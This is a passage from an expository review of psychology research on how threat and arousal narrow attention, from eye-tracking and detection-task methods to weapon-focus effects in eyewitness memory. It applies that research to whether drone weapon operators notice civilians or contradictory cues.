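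The last two experiments, with 33 people each, replaced the reward-coloured distractor with a physically salient one, such as a single red shape among green ones. People under threat tended to look at it more, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078). The evidence for a contrast between the two kinds of distractor was stronger (p = 0.010).

In *Arousal-Biased Competition Explains Reduced Distraction by Reward Cues under Threat*, Kim and Anderson (2020) repeated the reward experiment in a brain scanner and tracked the eyes of 27 people.

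| First look | Without threat | Under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Shape in the old reward colour | 20.7% | 17.3% |
| Average for another wrong shape | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Extra pull of the reward colour | 10.6 points | 7.0 points |

Threat reduced the extra pull of the reward colour by about a third. Brain regions involved in vision and attention responded more strongly to the colour under threat, although Kim and Anderson had expected a weaker response. They suggest that people used the stronger signal to mark the shape as something to ignore. If so, the strength of a person's brain response to an object is an unreliable guide to whether they will look at it.

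The 2020 paper also describes greater capture by salient objects under threat as an established result of the earlier work, but a p-value of 0.078 doesn't justify that. This matters here because an alert on a console is far more like the red shape than the reward colour.

### Whether a demanding task protects attention

Stanković and colleagues tested whether anxiety disrupts a difficult search. Thirty-one students watched clips from *The Shallows*, a film about a shark attack, before and midway through the task. In a separate session about a week apart, they watched a documentary about the Great Wall of China. The task was to find two odd shapes among eight and judge whether the lines inside them matched. The shapes formed a ring either near the centre of the screen or further out, and half the displays contained a distracting red item.

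The shark film raised state anxiety by about 15 points on a scale from 20 to 80, while the documentary lowered it by about 2. Performance hardly differed between the sessions. People averaged 1,321 milliseconds and 88.4% accuracy in the anxious session, and 1,344 milliseconds and 88.6% accuracy in the neutral one. The red item made them slower and less accurate in both sessions. They also responded about 50 milliseconds faster to shapes near the centre, and anxiety did not reliably alter that advantage. An initial analysis suggested that anxiety changed the difference in accuracy between centre and edge, but follow-up tests did not confirm it.

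Stanković and colleagues suggest that the hard task left little room for worry. This agrees with Robinson and colleagues' explanation of the Stroop results, but the experiment had no easy version of the search for comparison. The anxiety may also have faded during the task. Each session had 875 trials and only six minutes of film, and the students filled in the second anxiety questionnaire right after a clip, when their anxiety was probably near its peak.

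Attentional control theory predicts the reverse, that anxiety does more harm as a task becomes more demanding, because people run out of spare effort. Shi and colleagues' meta-analysis is consistent with this prediction. *Affective attention under cognitive load* also supports it, reporting that load reduced emotional biases but revealed impaired inhibition in anxious people.

Both could be true if a moderately demanding task crowds out worry and an extremely demanding one exceeds what effort can make up for. The kind of demand may also matter, since searching a display is different work from remembering a string of digits. Nobody yet knows at what level of demand a weapon operator would lose the protection, so keeping operators busy to calm them would be a mistake.

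### Perception and action under pressure

Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans extended the theory in 2012 to tasks that involve movement, such as shooting or playing sport. In their model, anxiety can affect what people attend to, how they interpret it and what they are inclined to do about it. An anxious operator might look at the person on the road for long enough but still mistake a pipe for a rifle and feel a stronger urge to attack.

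The model therefore explains some misread warnings that a loss of cues cannot. In these cases, an eye tracker would show that the operator had looked at the person, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that anxiety had played no part.

Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans also note that people can use extra effort to concentrate harder on the goal, to try to suppress their reactions to the threat, or to try to calm down. Only the first directly helps with checking an altitude, though the others may make it easier. The model's account of movement probably matters less for someone pressing a button than for a police officer aiming a pistol, but its account of interpretation could matter just as much.

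### The flashing alert and the quiet number

Easterbrook's hypothesis and attentional control theory make different predictions when a cue's importance to the operator doesn't match how much it stands out. Suppose a low-battery alert flashes at the edge of the screen while the operator is following the vehicle. If the alert is of low importance to the operator, Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts that an aroused operator will miss it. Attentional control theory predicts that the alert will capture attention, and that the operator will be more likely to miss the small grey altitude reading that contradicts the "hostile" label.

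| Cue | Easterbrook's hypothesis | Attentional control theory |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing alert that the operator considers minor | Missed | Captures attention |
| Grey altitude that the operator considers crucial | Used | At risk, because finding it takes deliberate control |
| Grey altitude that the operator considers minor | Missed | Missed |

The last row is a problem for accident investigators because both theories explain equally well why an operator would miss a faint number that seemed unimportant.

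Most of the older two-task experiments cannot distinguish the two theories, because the signals at the edge were less salient than the central task and both theories predicted that anxious people would miss them. Eysenck and colleagues identified six studies in which the secondary items were at least as salient as the main ones, and in these anxious people generally did not neglect them. In two of the six, the experimenters used electric shocks or unsettling music to make people anxious, and showed central and peripheral items of equal salience at the same time. Anxious people were much less likely than others to perceive the central item first. In another of the six, anxious people remembered more of the items furthest from where they were looking.

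These studies favour attentional control theory on the flashing alert, though they are old and several tested memory rather than detection. Eysenck and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody had varied salience systematically. Kim and Anderson's result for salient shapes also favours the theory, but not conclusively. Robinson and colleagues provide some indirect support, since threat of shock strengthens the brain's early response to an unexpected sound.

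Easterbrook's hypothesis fits the Stroop results better, because people who ignore irrelevant cues under threat should show less interference. But the distracting word in a Stroop task is part of the object people are already looking at, so the result is weak evidence about how they would respond to an alert at the edge of a screen. Stanković and colleagues also cite a shock experiment in which people searched more efficiently and missed fewer targets under threat, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of goal-directed attention.

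Broadbent's experiment with loud noise and faint words is the best evidence for the case of an inconspicuous number on a display. It favours attentional control theory, although noise is not the same as anxiety.

Even if a flashing alert captures the operator's attention, the operator may not act on it. In a driving simulation by Christopher Janelle and colleagues, anxious people looked towards the edge of the scene far more often than others when distractions appeared there, but they did worse at a secondary task that required responding to signals in that area.

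## How attentional narrowing is measured

In Janelle's driving study, eye-tracking data alone would have suggested that anxiety widened people's attention, but a count of missed signals alone would have suggested that anxiety narrowed it. A simulator study therefore needs both measures, taken with and without threat while the task stays the same.

### Responding to signals

In a peripheral detection task, people respond to occasional signals while they do something more important, and the experimenter counts the misses and times the responses. ISO has standardized a version for research on drivers, called the detection-response task.

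ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016) specifies that a signal comes on at random intervals of three to five seconds, so that people cannot predict it. The signal turns off when the person presses a button, or after one second if they have not. A first press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts is a hit. An earlier press is premature, and no press within the window is a miss.

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of signals, excluding signals for which the operator pressed too early. A ten-minute session has about 150 signals. If an operator presses too early on 3 of them and hits 126 of the rest, the hit rate is 126/147, or 86%. Researchers have to read the hit rate together with the average response time, which includes only hits, because very slow responses lower the hit rate without lengthening the average.

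The signal can be a light on a stalk attached to the person's head, a light fixed in front of them, or a vibration on the skin. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands* used response times to a vibration to measure mental workload, and the hit rate for a light to measure how much a task occupied the eyes. The same combination would be useful at a weapon console, where an operator who misses the light but responds promptly to the vibration is probably looking elsewhere, and one who is slow on both is probably overloaded.

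ISO warns that a task with one or more button presses a second can slow responses simply because the person's hands are busy. Hit rates can also be too high to distinguish easier tasks from harder ones. This happened among people who were not driving when the US road-safety agency NHTSA compared versions of the test, though their response times did distinguish the tasks.

Testing with signals in only one place also cannot show whether attention has narrowed or weakened everywhere. A frightened operator who misses more lights at the left edge of the console could be doing so for either reason. Ringer, Throneburg and colleagues (2016), in *Impairing the useful field of view in natural scenes*, describe two further flaws in the usual peripheral detection task. Experimenters rarely enlarge signals farther from the centre of gaze to compensate for poorer peripheral vision, and they rarely control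 how far a signal is from where the person is looking at that moment.

### The useful field of view and d-prime

The useful field of view is the area from which a person can take in information without moving their eyes or head. A commercial test of the same name measures it indirectly. According to *The functional relevance of visuospatial processing speed across the lifespan*, the test keeps the targets at fixed distances and shortens the display until people can no longer report them accurately. The score is therefore a display time rather than the width of the field. Ringer and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.52 between poor performance on the test and car crashes over the next three years, but they note that the test cannot run inside a driving or flight simulator.

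Counting hits at several distances is not enough either, because frightened people may press the button more readily. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this by including false alarms, which are "yes" responses when there was no target:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An operator with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a *d′* of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. If threat raises false alarms to 40% and hits stay at 90%, *d′* falls to 1.53, a decline that can't be seen from the hit rate alone.

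Baertsch, Huang and Menozzi (2023), in *Head-mounted display versus computer monitor for visual attention screening*, used a four-minute test in which a six-digit number flashed for 300 milliseconds over a film of a car journey, either in the centre or 15.3 degrees to the left or right. Participants reported whether the number contained a 3. They did worse in a virtual-reality headset than at a monitor, so scores from a headset simulator are not comparable with scores from an ordinary console.

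### Telling tunneling from general interference

Suppose an operator's *d′* is 2.5 at 3, 6 and 9 degrees from the point of gaze when there is no threat. If threat lowers it to 2.0 at all three distances, the result is general interference, an equal loss everywhere. If threat lowers it to 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, the loss grows with distance, and that is true spatial tunneling. In symbols, the loss at distance *e* is

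*g* + *t* × *e*,

where *g* is general interference and *t* is the extra loss per degree. Evidence of tunneling requires a *t* reliably above zero, which statisticians call an interaction between threat and distance. A person can suffer both kinds of loss at once.

Ringer and colleagues ran this test with mental workload in place of threat. People looked freely at photographs for a later memory test while an eye tracker followed their gaze. About every seventh time their eyes paused, striped patches briefly appeared around the point of gaze, and people reported whether the stripes were tilted. The researchers made the patches farther from the point of gaze larger and adjusted how long the patches stayed visible, so that people could judge near and far patches about equally well when they had no other task.

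In the first experiment, people also had to tell a rotated L from a T at the exact point where they were looking. In the second, they listened to a list of letters and responded when a letter matched the one a set number of places earlier.

| | L or T at the point of gaze | Spoken letters |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 12 |
| *d′* for the patches without the added load | 4.33 | 2.97 |
| Overall loss with the added load | 3.23 | 0.73 |
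| Extra loss per degree from the point of gaze | 0.085 (p = 0.012) | 0.023 (p = 0.154) |

Both tasks caused general interference, but only the visual one caused statistically significant tunneling. That tunneling was small, totaling about 0.5 between the nearest and farthest patches, compared with an overall loss of 3.23.

Ringer and colleagues conclude that tunneling requires a demanding task at the centre of vision. They suggest that attention may start at the point of gaze and spread outwards, so a hard central task leaves too little time for it to reach the edge. The contrast between their two experiments is weaker than this conclusion implies, because a significant result in only one of them does not prove that the two differ. A rough comparison of the published slopes gives a *z* of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

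The distinction still affects how to design a study of threat. An operator examining a suspect vehicle already has a demanding task at the centre of vision, which could cause tunneling without any fear. If danger adds to the tunneling, it may do so only by making the operator study the vehicle harder. The experimenter therefore has to keep the central task equally difficult in the threatening and safe conditions, and check that people do it equally well in both.

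Enlarging targets far from the point of gaze is the right way to study attention because it compensates for weaker peripheral vision. Operators do not have that compensation when a pedestrian appears at the edge of a video frame. Ringer and colleagues concede that, for practical purposes, any second task might produce something like tunnel vision outside the laboratory. A study meant to predict whether operators will miss civilians should use figures of realistic size, but it should not attribute the whole loss to attention.

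Their participants were not under threat. Stanković and colleagues' shark-film experiment came closer to the test needed and found no reliable sign of tunneling.

### Where the eyes go

Eye trackers record fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes take in detail. Dwell time is the total time a person spends looking at one area, such as the track display. Scan coverage is how much of the scene the fixations span. One way to measure it is to draw the smallest outline that encloses all the fixations and calculate its area.

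Gaze entropy measures how evenly a person divides their looking among areas. If *p* is the share of fixations on each area,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

An operator who looks equally at four panes gives each a share of 0.25. Each pane contributes 0.25 × 2, or 0.5 bits, and the total is 2 bits, the maximum for four panes. If the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the first pane contributes about 0.20 bits and the others about 0.22 each, for a total of about 0.85 bits.

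Researchers can use shares of dwell time instead of shares of fixations. In *Structural Coupling Between Shannon Entropy and Dwell-Time Entropy*, Lee and Jung (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between the two in 20 students who monitored simulated nuclear emergencies. They caution that some of this correlation may be mathematical, because more fixations on an area usually mean more time spent there.

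This kind of entropy ignores the order of looking. Transition entropy measures how unpredictable the next move is:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) Σ *p*(*j* | *i*) log₂ *p*(*j* | *i*),

where *p*(*j* | *i*) is the probability of moving to area *j* from area *i*. An operator who always checks the four panes in the same order has a transition entropy of 0 bits, while one who moves at random to any of the other three has 1.58 bits. Both could look at every pane equally often and score 2 bits on the simpler measure.

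The result also depends on how the researcher divides the screen. Eight panes viewed equally give 3 bits, and more panes would give a higher maximum, so scores from different consoles are not directly comparable. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* notes that with finer divisions, many of the possible moves never occur in the recording, which makes the estimates unstable. Thirty areas allow 870 different moves between them, far more than an operator can make in the few seconds before an attack.

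Gaze is especially hard to analyse on drone video because the important areas move. In *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots*, Duval, Paas and colleagues addressed this by training software to recognise objects in the pilot's view and match them to the direction of gaze. Eight people wore eye-tracking glasses while flying a small drone around a robot arm. A similar method could record whether a weapon operator looked at a person walking through the frame, if the software detected that person.

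### Why a narrow scan can be a good one

Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, recorded 36 pilots as they made a simulated instrument landing at Seattle–Tacoma airport. Cloud hid the runway until late in the descent. Pilots who flew the approach well looked outside less, and their scans were more compact and organised. Treating a small scan area as evidence of narrowing would therefore have misclassified the better pilots as impaired.

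Lee and Jung likewise cite earlier work in which people with a better understanding of a nuclear emergency had lower gaze entropy. But *Cognition in the cockpit* describes novice pilots as focusing narrowly, because they watch the instruments while experts also use what they see outside. These findings are compatible because a compact scan reflects skill when it covers the information the task requires, and in Fu and colleagues' simulator there was little to see through the window. For the operator in the cabin, the same scan would be dangerous if it left out the altitude or the edge of the frame. The researcher therefore has to decide before the session which cues the operator needs.

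Eye movements are an imperfect measure of attention because operators can look at a cue without noticing it, which is called inattentional blindness, and can notice things without moving their eyes. Ringer and colleagues describe driving studies in which a spoken task made people's fixations cluster near the centre, which looked like tunneling. In other simulator studies that tested detection directly, a spoken task reduced detection equally at every distance from the centre.

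Eye trackers are not accurate enough to settle some questions. The one Fu and colleagues used has a stated accuracy of 0.5 to 1 degree, which is about 6 to 11 millimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away. If a red "hostile" label and a small grey altitude reading are closer together than that, the recording cannot show which one the operator looked at.

A better test is to plant a cue that ought to change the decision. For example, the simulator could show an altitude that contradicts the label and record whether the operator looks at it, reports it and holds fire. If the operator looks but says nothing, questions right after the run can help show whether the operator failed to register the cue or misread it. The questions will also lead the operator to expect more such cues, so a researcher can test each operator with only a few unexpected ones.

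### Making a simulator frightening

Experimenters can threaten volunteers with electric shocks, show them alarming films, or mislead them about a danger, as in the fake dive. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans had police officers face an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges. A weapon simulator can add the voices of a patrol under attack, or a senior officer can assess the operator. However, an assessment may make the operator anxious about failing rather than afraid for the patrol. The voices add to the workload, so a fair comparison would include equally frequent and complicated radio calls in the safe condition.

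The experimenter then has to check that the threat worked. Pupil size is a convenient measure because the eye tracker already records it, but pupils also respond to light, so a bright explosion on the video could shrink them just as the operator became frightened. Duval and colleagues added a chest strap to measure heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, because scene brightness does not affect it. They expected it to fall as flying became harder, so it cannot separate fear from effort. A short questionnaire on state anxiety helps distinguish them, but it interrupts the task and depends on candid answers.

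Some recent studies of pilots varied difficulty instead of danger. Duval and colleagues had volunteers fly a real drone and made a robot arm move in more complicated ways. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* compared inexperienced pilots' gaze on easy and difficult simulated flights. Both designs help establish how workload changes visual scanning, an effect that studies of threat have to account for.

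Ethical rules limit how much threat researchers can create. Volunteers must normally consent and be free to stop, so they know that nothing terrible will happen to them. An experimenter could make the task more like an operator's by giving a willing partner a mild shock when the volunteer makes a mistake, but could not expose a real patrol to gunfire. Simulator studies therefore do not test how people scan a display when they believe that their next decision will kill someone, or when they have worked under that belief for months. Extrapolating from mild threats is risky, because stronger fear might change how people scan rather than just narrow their attention further.

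## Whether narrowing follows position or importance

Psychologists have proposed two accounts of which cues people miss when threat narrows their attention. In the spatial account, people take in information from a smaller area around their point of gaze, so the operator in the cabin would be most likely to miss the person at the edge of the video. In the priority account, people miss low-priority cues wherever they are, even beside what they are looking at, so the operator could just as easily miss the grey altitude next to the "hostile" label.

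### Why most early experiments could not decide

In most of the early two-task experiments, the main task was in front of people and the less important one was off to the side. Bursill's participants, for example, kept two pointers aligned while they watched for lights further out. Pearson (1982), in *The Effect of Arousal on a Selective Attention Task*, notes that heat made participants miss more lights, especially the most distant ones, and that Bursill took this as a "funneling of the field of awareness". But the lights were also less important than the pointers, so either position or importance could explain the result.

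| Cue | If position decides | If priority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Important, near the point of gaze | Kept | Kept |
| Important, at the edge | Lost | Kept |
| Unimportant, near the point of gaze | Kept | Lost |
| Unimportant, at the edge | Lost | Lost |

An experiment that compares only the top and bottom rows cannot separate the effects of position and importance. It also needs an important cue at the edge or an unimportant one near the point of gaze.

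### Useful cues at the edge of vision

Cornsweet tested the second row in 1969. People looked at a point two feet away, with one central light 5 degrees to its left and another 5 degrees to its right. On each trial one of these lights came on, and they pressed the matching button. A click warned them 0.8 seconds beforehand. Another light sat on each side of the head, 90 degrees from the point of gaze. On half the trials, the side light nearer to the coming central light lit up half a second before it, so anyone who noticed the side light could prepare to press the correct button.

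The side light made people respond significantly faster in the condition with electric shocks, but made no significant difference without them. If threat shrank the area people take in, a light at 90 degrees should have been among the first things they stopped noticing. According to Pearson, Cornsweet thought people responded faster because the side lights were relevant to the task and they were highly motivated to use them to avoid a shock.

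However, the experiment was a lenient test. Neither central light was on during that half second, so the side light had little competition. A light that suddenly comes on also draws stimulus-driven attention, which anxiety should strengthen according to attentional control theory. A pedestrian who walks into a video frame doesn't flash, and noticing one doesn't protect the operator from harm.

*Cognitive tunneling* (1983) put the main task at the edge of vision. High-school volunteers made a visual discrimination as quickly as they could, both alone and in front of an audience that was evaluating them. Their pulse rates served as a check on arousal. If narrowing follows importance, stress should not harm a main task just because it is off to the side. The results partially supported this prediction. However, an audience threatens people with embarrassment rather than injury. A finding of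 no harm is also weak evidence, because a small decline is easy to miss.

### Loud noise and likely signals

Hockey used noise to test whether signals in the centre are favoured because of their position or because people expect them. He first repeated Bursill's experiment with loud noise instead of heat. People detected more of the central lights and fewer of the outer ones. But they had noticed central lights more often from the start, so they may have come to believe that those lights flashed more often.

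In a second experiment, published in 1970, each light stayed on until the person responded, so nobody could miss a signal and misjudge how often that light came on. In one condition, all the lights were equally likely to come on. In the other, signals were weighted four to one towards the central lights. The central lights were 20 degrees from the centre, and the others were at 50 and 80 degrees.

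In Hockey's experiment, when the central lights were more likely, people responded faster to them and slower to the outer ones in 100 decibels of noise than in 70. When all the lights were equally likely, noise gave the central ones no advantage. Spencer (1987), in *Effects of noise on visual orienting*, reports that with equally likely lights people got better at tracking and worse at responding to the lights, which looks more like general interference than a shrinking field of view. Hockey's result suggests that arousal slows responses to whatever a person does not expect, which is worrying if an operator rarely sees civilians near a target.

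Spencer also describes a 1973 experiment in which Hockey let people see any of three displays briefly by pressing a button. Noise made them check the displays most likely to have a fault even more often. As the session went on, people in quiet conditions increasingly took a second look before they reported a fault, and noise reduced this. An operator needs to take the same kind of second look when an altitude contradicts a label. Distance from the point of gaze can hardly explain why people chose not to press a button.

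Other researchers had trouble repeating Hockey's result with the lights. Forster and Grierson moved the likely signals to the outer positions and found that people responded faster to these signals, but noise did not increase this advantage. They then tried to reproduce the original experiment in Hockey's own laboratory and found no significant effect of noise. Hartley tried again in 1981, with mixed results.

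| | Hockey | Forster and Grierson | Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud condition | 100 dB | 92 dB | 95 dB |
| Time on target in the tracking task | 60–70% | 30–40% | 65% |
| Effect of noise on tracking | Better | No significant effect | Worse |
| Effect of noise on responses to lights | Faster for central, slower for outer | No significant effect | Faster for central, slower for outer |

Forster and Grierson's failure to reproduce Hockey's effect is weaker evidence against it than it seems. They tested eight people, and Hartley calculated that they needed 32 for an 85% chance of reproducing the effect. The tracking equipment had also been altered since Hockey used it, which may be why their participants found the task much harder and perhaps stopped treating it as the main one.

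Pearson ran two experiments with a simpler task. People pressed a key when a dot appeared either at the centre of a screen or on a circle around it, up to 13.25 degrees away. In some blocks, 120 of the 144 dots appeared at the centre, and in others 120 appeared on the circle. People responded faster to dots in the likely place and to dots at the centre, and noise of 100 decibels changed neither advantage. From the results of 17 people in the first experiment and 16 in the second, she concluded that arousal might not narrow attention at all. That conclusion goes too far, because her most distant dots were closer to the centre than Hockey's nearest lights, and people had no second task competing for their attention.

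Pearson also wrote that nobody had found noise to increase selectivity for signals that people expected at the edge. Spencer, whom Hockey supervised, reports that Hockey had found something very similar in 1969, when noise improved detection of outer signals that he had given high priority. If Spencer's description is right, results with noise, like those with shock, support the priority answer in the second row of the table.

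Spencer's eleven experiments suggest why the effect is inconsistent. When a cue showed people where to attend just before each target, 90-decibel noise made no difference, perhaps because their attention was already as focused as it could be. When they learned the likely location only once, before a block of trials, noise helped them keep attending to it. Spencer attributed the effects of noise to a change of strategy rather than an automatic process. If he is right, noise is a poor substitute for fear, because people who fear for their lives may not choose the same strategy as people who are only putting up with loud noise.

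### Arousal-biased competition

In *Arousal-biased competition in perception and memory*, Mather and Sutherland (2011) proposed a more general version of the view that narrowing follows priority, with no special role for position. Objects compete for limited attention, and those that stand out or matter to the task have an advantage. Arousal increases that advantage, so high-priority objects receive more attention and low-priority ones receive less.

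A simple formula can illustrate this, although it is not part of the theory. Let *p* be an object's priority and *g* the gain, a number that rises with arousal. The object's share of attention is then

*p*^*g* / Σ *p*^*g*,

where the sum covers all the competing objects.

| Cue | Priority | Share at *g* = 1 | Share at *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| "Hostile" label | 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
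| Person at the edge of the frame | 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The person's share falls by almost half. If the operator's main job were to look for civilians, the person might have a priority of 5 and the vehicle 2. The same rise in arousal would then increase the person's share from 0.50 to 0.66, even though the person was at the same spot on the screen.

The proposed mechanism involves noradrenaline, a chemical messenger released by the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells whose fibres reach nearly all of the brain and spinal cord. *The Locus Coeruleus- Norepinephrine System in Stress and Arousal* (Ross and Van Bockstaele, 2021) describes how stressful events activate these cells to release noradrenaline. Computer models suggest that noradrenaline increases gain across the brain, which strengthens the response to strong signals relative to weak ones. This could explain why things as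 different as noise and electric shocks sometimes have similar effects on attention, but the models do not establish that it does.

Lee, Itti and Mather tested the theory by having people search for a line tilted at 55 degrees. For some people the other lines were at 80 degrees, so the target stood out, and for others they were at 50 degrees, so it didn't. Seeing unpleasant pictures before the searches helped people learn to perceive the target when it stood out and hindered them when it didn't. The target was always the same line, so the surrounding lines must have caused the difference. The altitude on a track display has a similar disadvantage if it sits among several other small grey numbers. But people in the experiment had many trials to learn the target, whereas an operator may get only one chance to notice a contradiction.

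Van Steenbergen and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because their positive pictures widened people's pupils without making attention more selective. The theory is also hard to refute unless researchers establish each object's priority in advance. Vision is less sharp away from the point of gaze, so an object at the edge usually stands out less. Suppose two identical figures have priorities of 4 near the point of gaze and 2 at the edge, because the second looks blurrier. As *g* rises from 1 to 2, their shares go from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.80 and 0.20. An experimenter would see a loss at the edge and might conclude that the field of view had shrunk. Position can therefore matter even if priority determines the shares, which is another reason to enlarge the more distant targets, as Ringer and colleagues did.

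### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Threat may also change what kind of detail people can see, wherever they attend. Lojowska, Gladwin and colleagues (2015), in *Freezing Promotes Perception of Coarse Visual Features*, asked 34 people to look at a dot and judge which way a patch of stripes was tilted. The patch appeared for 40 milliseconds, 4 degrees to the left or right, with either coarse stripes (3 light-dark pairs per degree) or fine ones (6 per degree). A red dot meant a 50% chance of an electric shock, and a green dot meant safety. A computer adjusted the tilt to keep people correct 75% of the time, so a smaller tilt indicated better perception.

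Under threat, people got better at judging coarse stripes (p = 0.027) and worse at judging fine ones (p = 0.049). The average tilt they needed to judge fine stripes rose from 2.30 to 3.19 degrees. Their hearts also slowed more under threat, and people whose hearts slowed more tended to improve more on coarse stripes.

These results are fragile. The researchers had left out six people with signs of depression, and when they included them, the difference between threat's effects on coarse and fine stripes was no longer significant (p = 0.22). It became significant again when they adjusted for depression scores. Earlier experiments with fearful faces and with threats of shock had found similar shifts towards coarse patterns, which makes the result more believable. But every patch was 4 degrees from the dot, so the experiment did not test whether the effect depends on distance.

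The slower heartbeat is a sign of freezing. *Freeze for action* (Roelofs, 2017) distinguishes freezing, in which an animal keeps still, watches closely and prepares to act, from fight-or-flight, which speeds up the heart. A researcher who measures an operator's heart rate could therefore mistake freezing for calm. It is uncertain whether people see fine detail any better once they switch to fight-or-flight. An operator who sits still and waits for the moment to approve an attack might be closer to freezing than to fight-or-flight, but that is a guess.

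### The person and the altitude

If threat shrinks the area around the point of gaze, an operator staring at the vehicle will tend to miss a person at the edge of the frame, even after strict orders to watch for civilians, but should still see someone walking right beside the vehicle. If threat instead narrows attention according to priority, orders and expectations matter more than distance. An operator looking for civilians may notice the person at the edge at least as readily as before, while one who expects only fighters could miss somebody next to the vehicle. A shift towards coarse vision would let the operator notice that someone is there but make it harder to see whether that person is carrying a rifle or a pipe.

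The predictions for the altitude are almost the reverse. When the operator looks at the "hostile" label, the number beside it is well inside even a narrow field of view, so the spatial answer predicts that the operator will take it in. The priority answer predicts a miss if the operator treats the label as conclusive, or if the much more conspicuous red label draws attention away from the grey number. An operator who decides to check the altitude may still have trouble reading it, because reading small digits requires seeing fine detail.

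## Weapon focus in eyewitness memory

Much of the evidence on attentional narrowing comes from experiments using lights, dots and stripes. Eyewitness research uses images or events involving a person who may be armed, which is closer to what a weapon operator watches. Its main subject is the weapon focus effect: witnesses often remember a person's face and clothing less accurately if that person was holding a weapon. The usual explanation is that witnesses look at the weapon and so take in less of everything else. Recent experiments cast doubt on both the explanation and the effect.

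### A gun or a cheque

Textbooks usually trace research on weapon focus to a 1976 conference paper by Johnson and Scott, who had volunteers wait outside a laboratory. Some overheard a harmless conversation about equipment, and then a man walked out with a pen in his greasy hands. Others overheard an argument, breaking glass and falling chairs before the man came out with a bloodstained letter opener. Later, 49% of those who saw the pen picked him out from 50 photographs, compared with 33% of those who saw the letter opener.

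The volunteers had no reason to think the fight was staged, so they were probably more frightened than people who watch a crime on a screen. But those who saw the letter opener had also heard a fight and seen blood, so the weapon itself may not have caused the difference.

In 1987, Elizabeth Loftus, Geoffrey Loftus and Jane Messo showed students slides of a man and a cashier in a restaurant, varying only whether the man held a gun or a cheque. On average, students looked at the gun 3.8 times and at the cheque 2.4 times, and their looks at the gun lasted longer (242 milliseconds, compared with 200).

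The students then tried to find the man in a 12-person lineup. Of those who had seen the cheque, 39% succeeded, compared with 11% of those who had seen the gun, which is barely better than the 8% expected from guessing. That experiment had only 36 students, but there was also a difference in a second one with 80, where the rates were 35% and 15%. Later researchers have not consistently found an effect on lineups, as Carlson and Carlson (2012) point out.

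Two later experiments are closer to an operator's work. In 2007, Hope and Wright gave people a secondary task during a slide show of a robbery, and people responded more slowly when the slide contained a weapon or an odd object. This is direct evidence of interference during viewing, which a memory test cannot provide. In 2013, Biggs and colleagues showed photographs of people holding weapons or ordinary objects for five seconds each. Viewers looked longer at the weapons and less at the faces. Some viewers held a gun, which made them look more at faces overall but did not reduce their tendency to look at the weapons in the pictures.

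### The size of the effect

Steblay (1992), in *Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect*, combined 19 tests with 2,082 participants. The presence of a weapon lowered the accuracy of descriptions by roughly 0.55 standard deviations and the accuracy of lineup identifications by roughly 0.13. The average witness who saw a weapon therefore described the person less accurately than about 71% of the witnesses who saw no weapon. An effect of 0.13 would lower a 50% rate of correct identifications to about 44%.

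Fawcett, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Of guns and geese*, found an overall weapon focus effect of 0.53. The effect varied with the level of threat, the time people had to look, and the delay before the memory test. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kocab and Sporer found a larger effect when the weapon appeared during a crime. They expected guns to have a larger effect than other weapons but found the reverse. Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2024), in *Is a knife the same as a plunger?*, report Kocab and Sporer's suggestion that knives may frighten people more than guns do because the injuries are more gruesome.

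These averages come mostly from staged events. Fawcett and colleagues found no difference between laboratory, simulated and real-world settings, which is some reassurance. But Valentine, Pickering and Darling reported in 2003 that among 640 witnesses who attended lineups organised by London's Metropolitan Police, a weapon's presence had no independent effect on whether they identified the suspect.

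Neither result settles what happens in real crimes. Police records rarely prove that the suspect was guilty, so a witness who picks the suspect may be wrong. Armed and unarmed crimes also differ in other ways, such as how long they last and how close the victim is to the attacker. Cooper, Kennedy and colleagues (2002), in *Weapon focus in sexual assault memories of prostitutes*, noted that little was known about whether the effect holds outside the laboratory. According to *Looking down the barrel of a gun* (2016), courts rarely admit testimony about weapon focus even though experts recognise the effect.

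### Threat or surprise

One explanation for the effect is that the threat of a weapon raises arousal, which narrows attention to the weapon, as Easterbrook's hypothesis would predict. The other is that the weapon is unusual. People seldom see a gun in a restaurant, and they look longer at things that do not belong. In a 1978 experiment, Geoffrey Loftus and Norman Mackworth showed people line drawings for four seconds each, including a farm with either a tractor or an octopus in it. People looked at the octopus sooner, more often and for longer. Later researchers confirmed that people look longer at out-of-place objects, but disagreed about whether they find them sooner.

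Kerri Pickel separated the two explanations in 1998 with a silent video of a man approaching the receptionist at a hair salon. He carried scissors, a handgun, a wallet, a whole raw chicken or nothing. Scissors are potentially dangerous but ordinary in a salon, while a raw chicken is harmless but bizarre. Viewers remembered the man less well when the object was unusual for a salon. Whether it was dangerous made little difference.

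Pickel's later experiments supported the same conclusion. In 1999 she found that a gun did not impair memory if the man holding it was at a shooting range or was a police officer. In 2009 she found that a knife impaired memory more than a knitting needle when a woman held it, but less when a man held it. The knife is more dangerous whoever holds it, so threat alone cannot explain the reversal.

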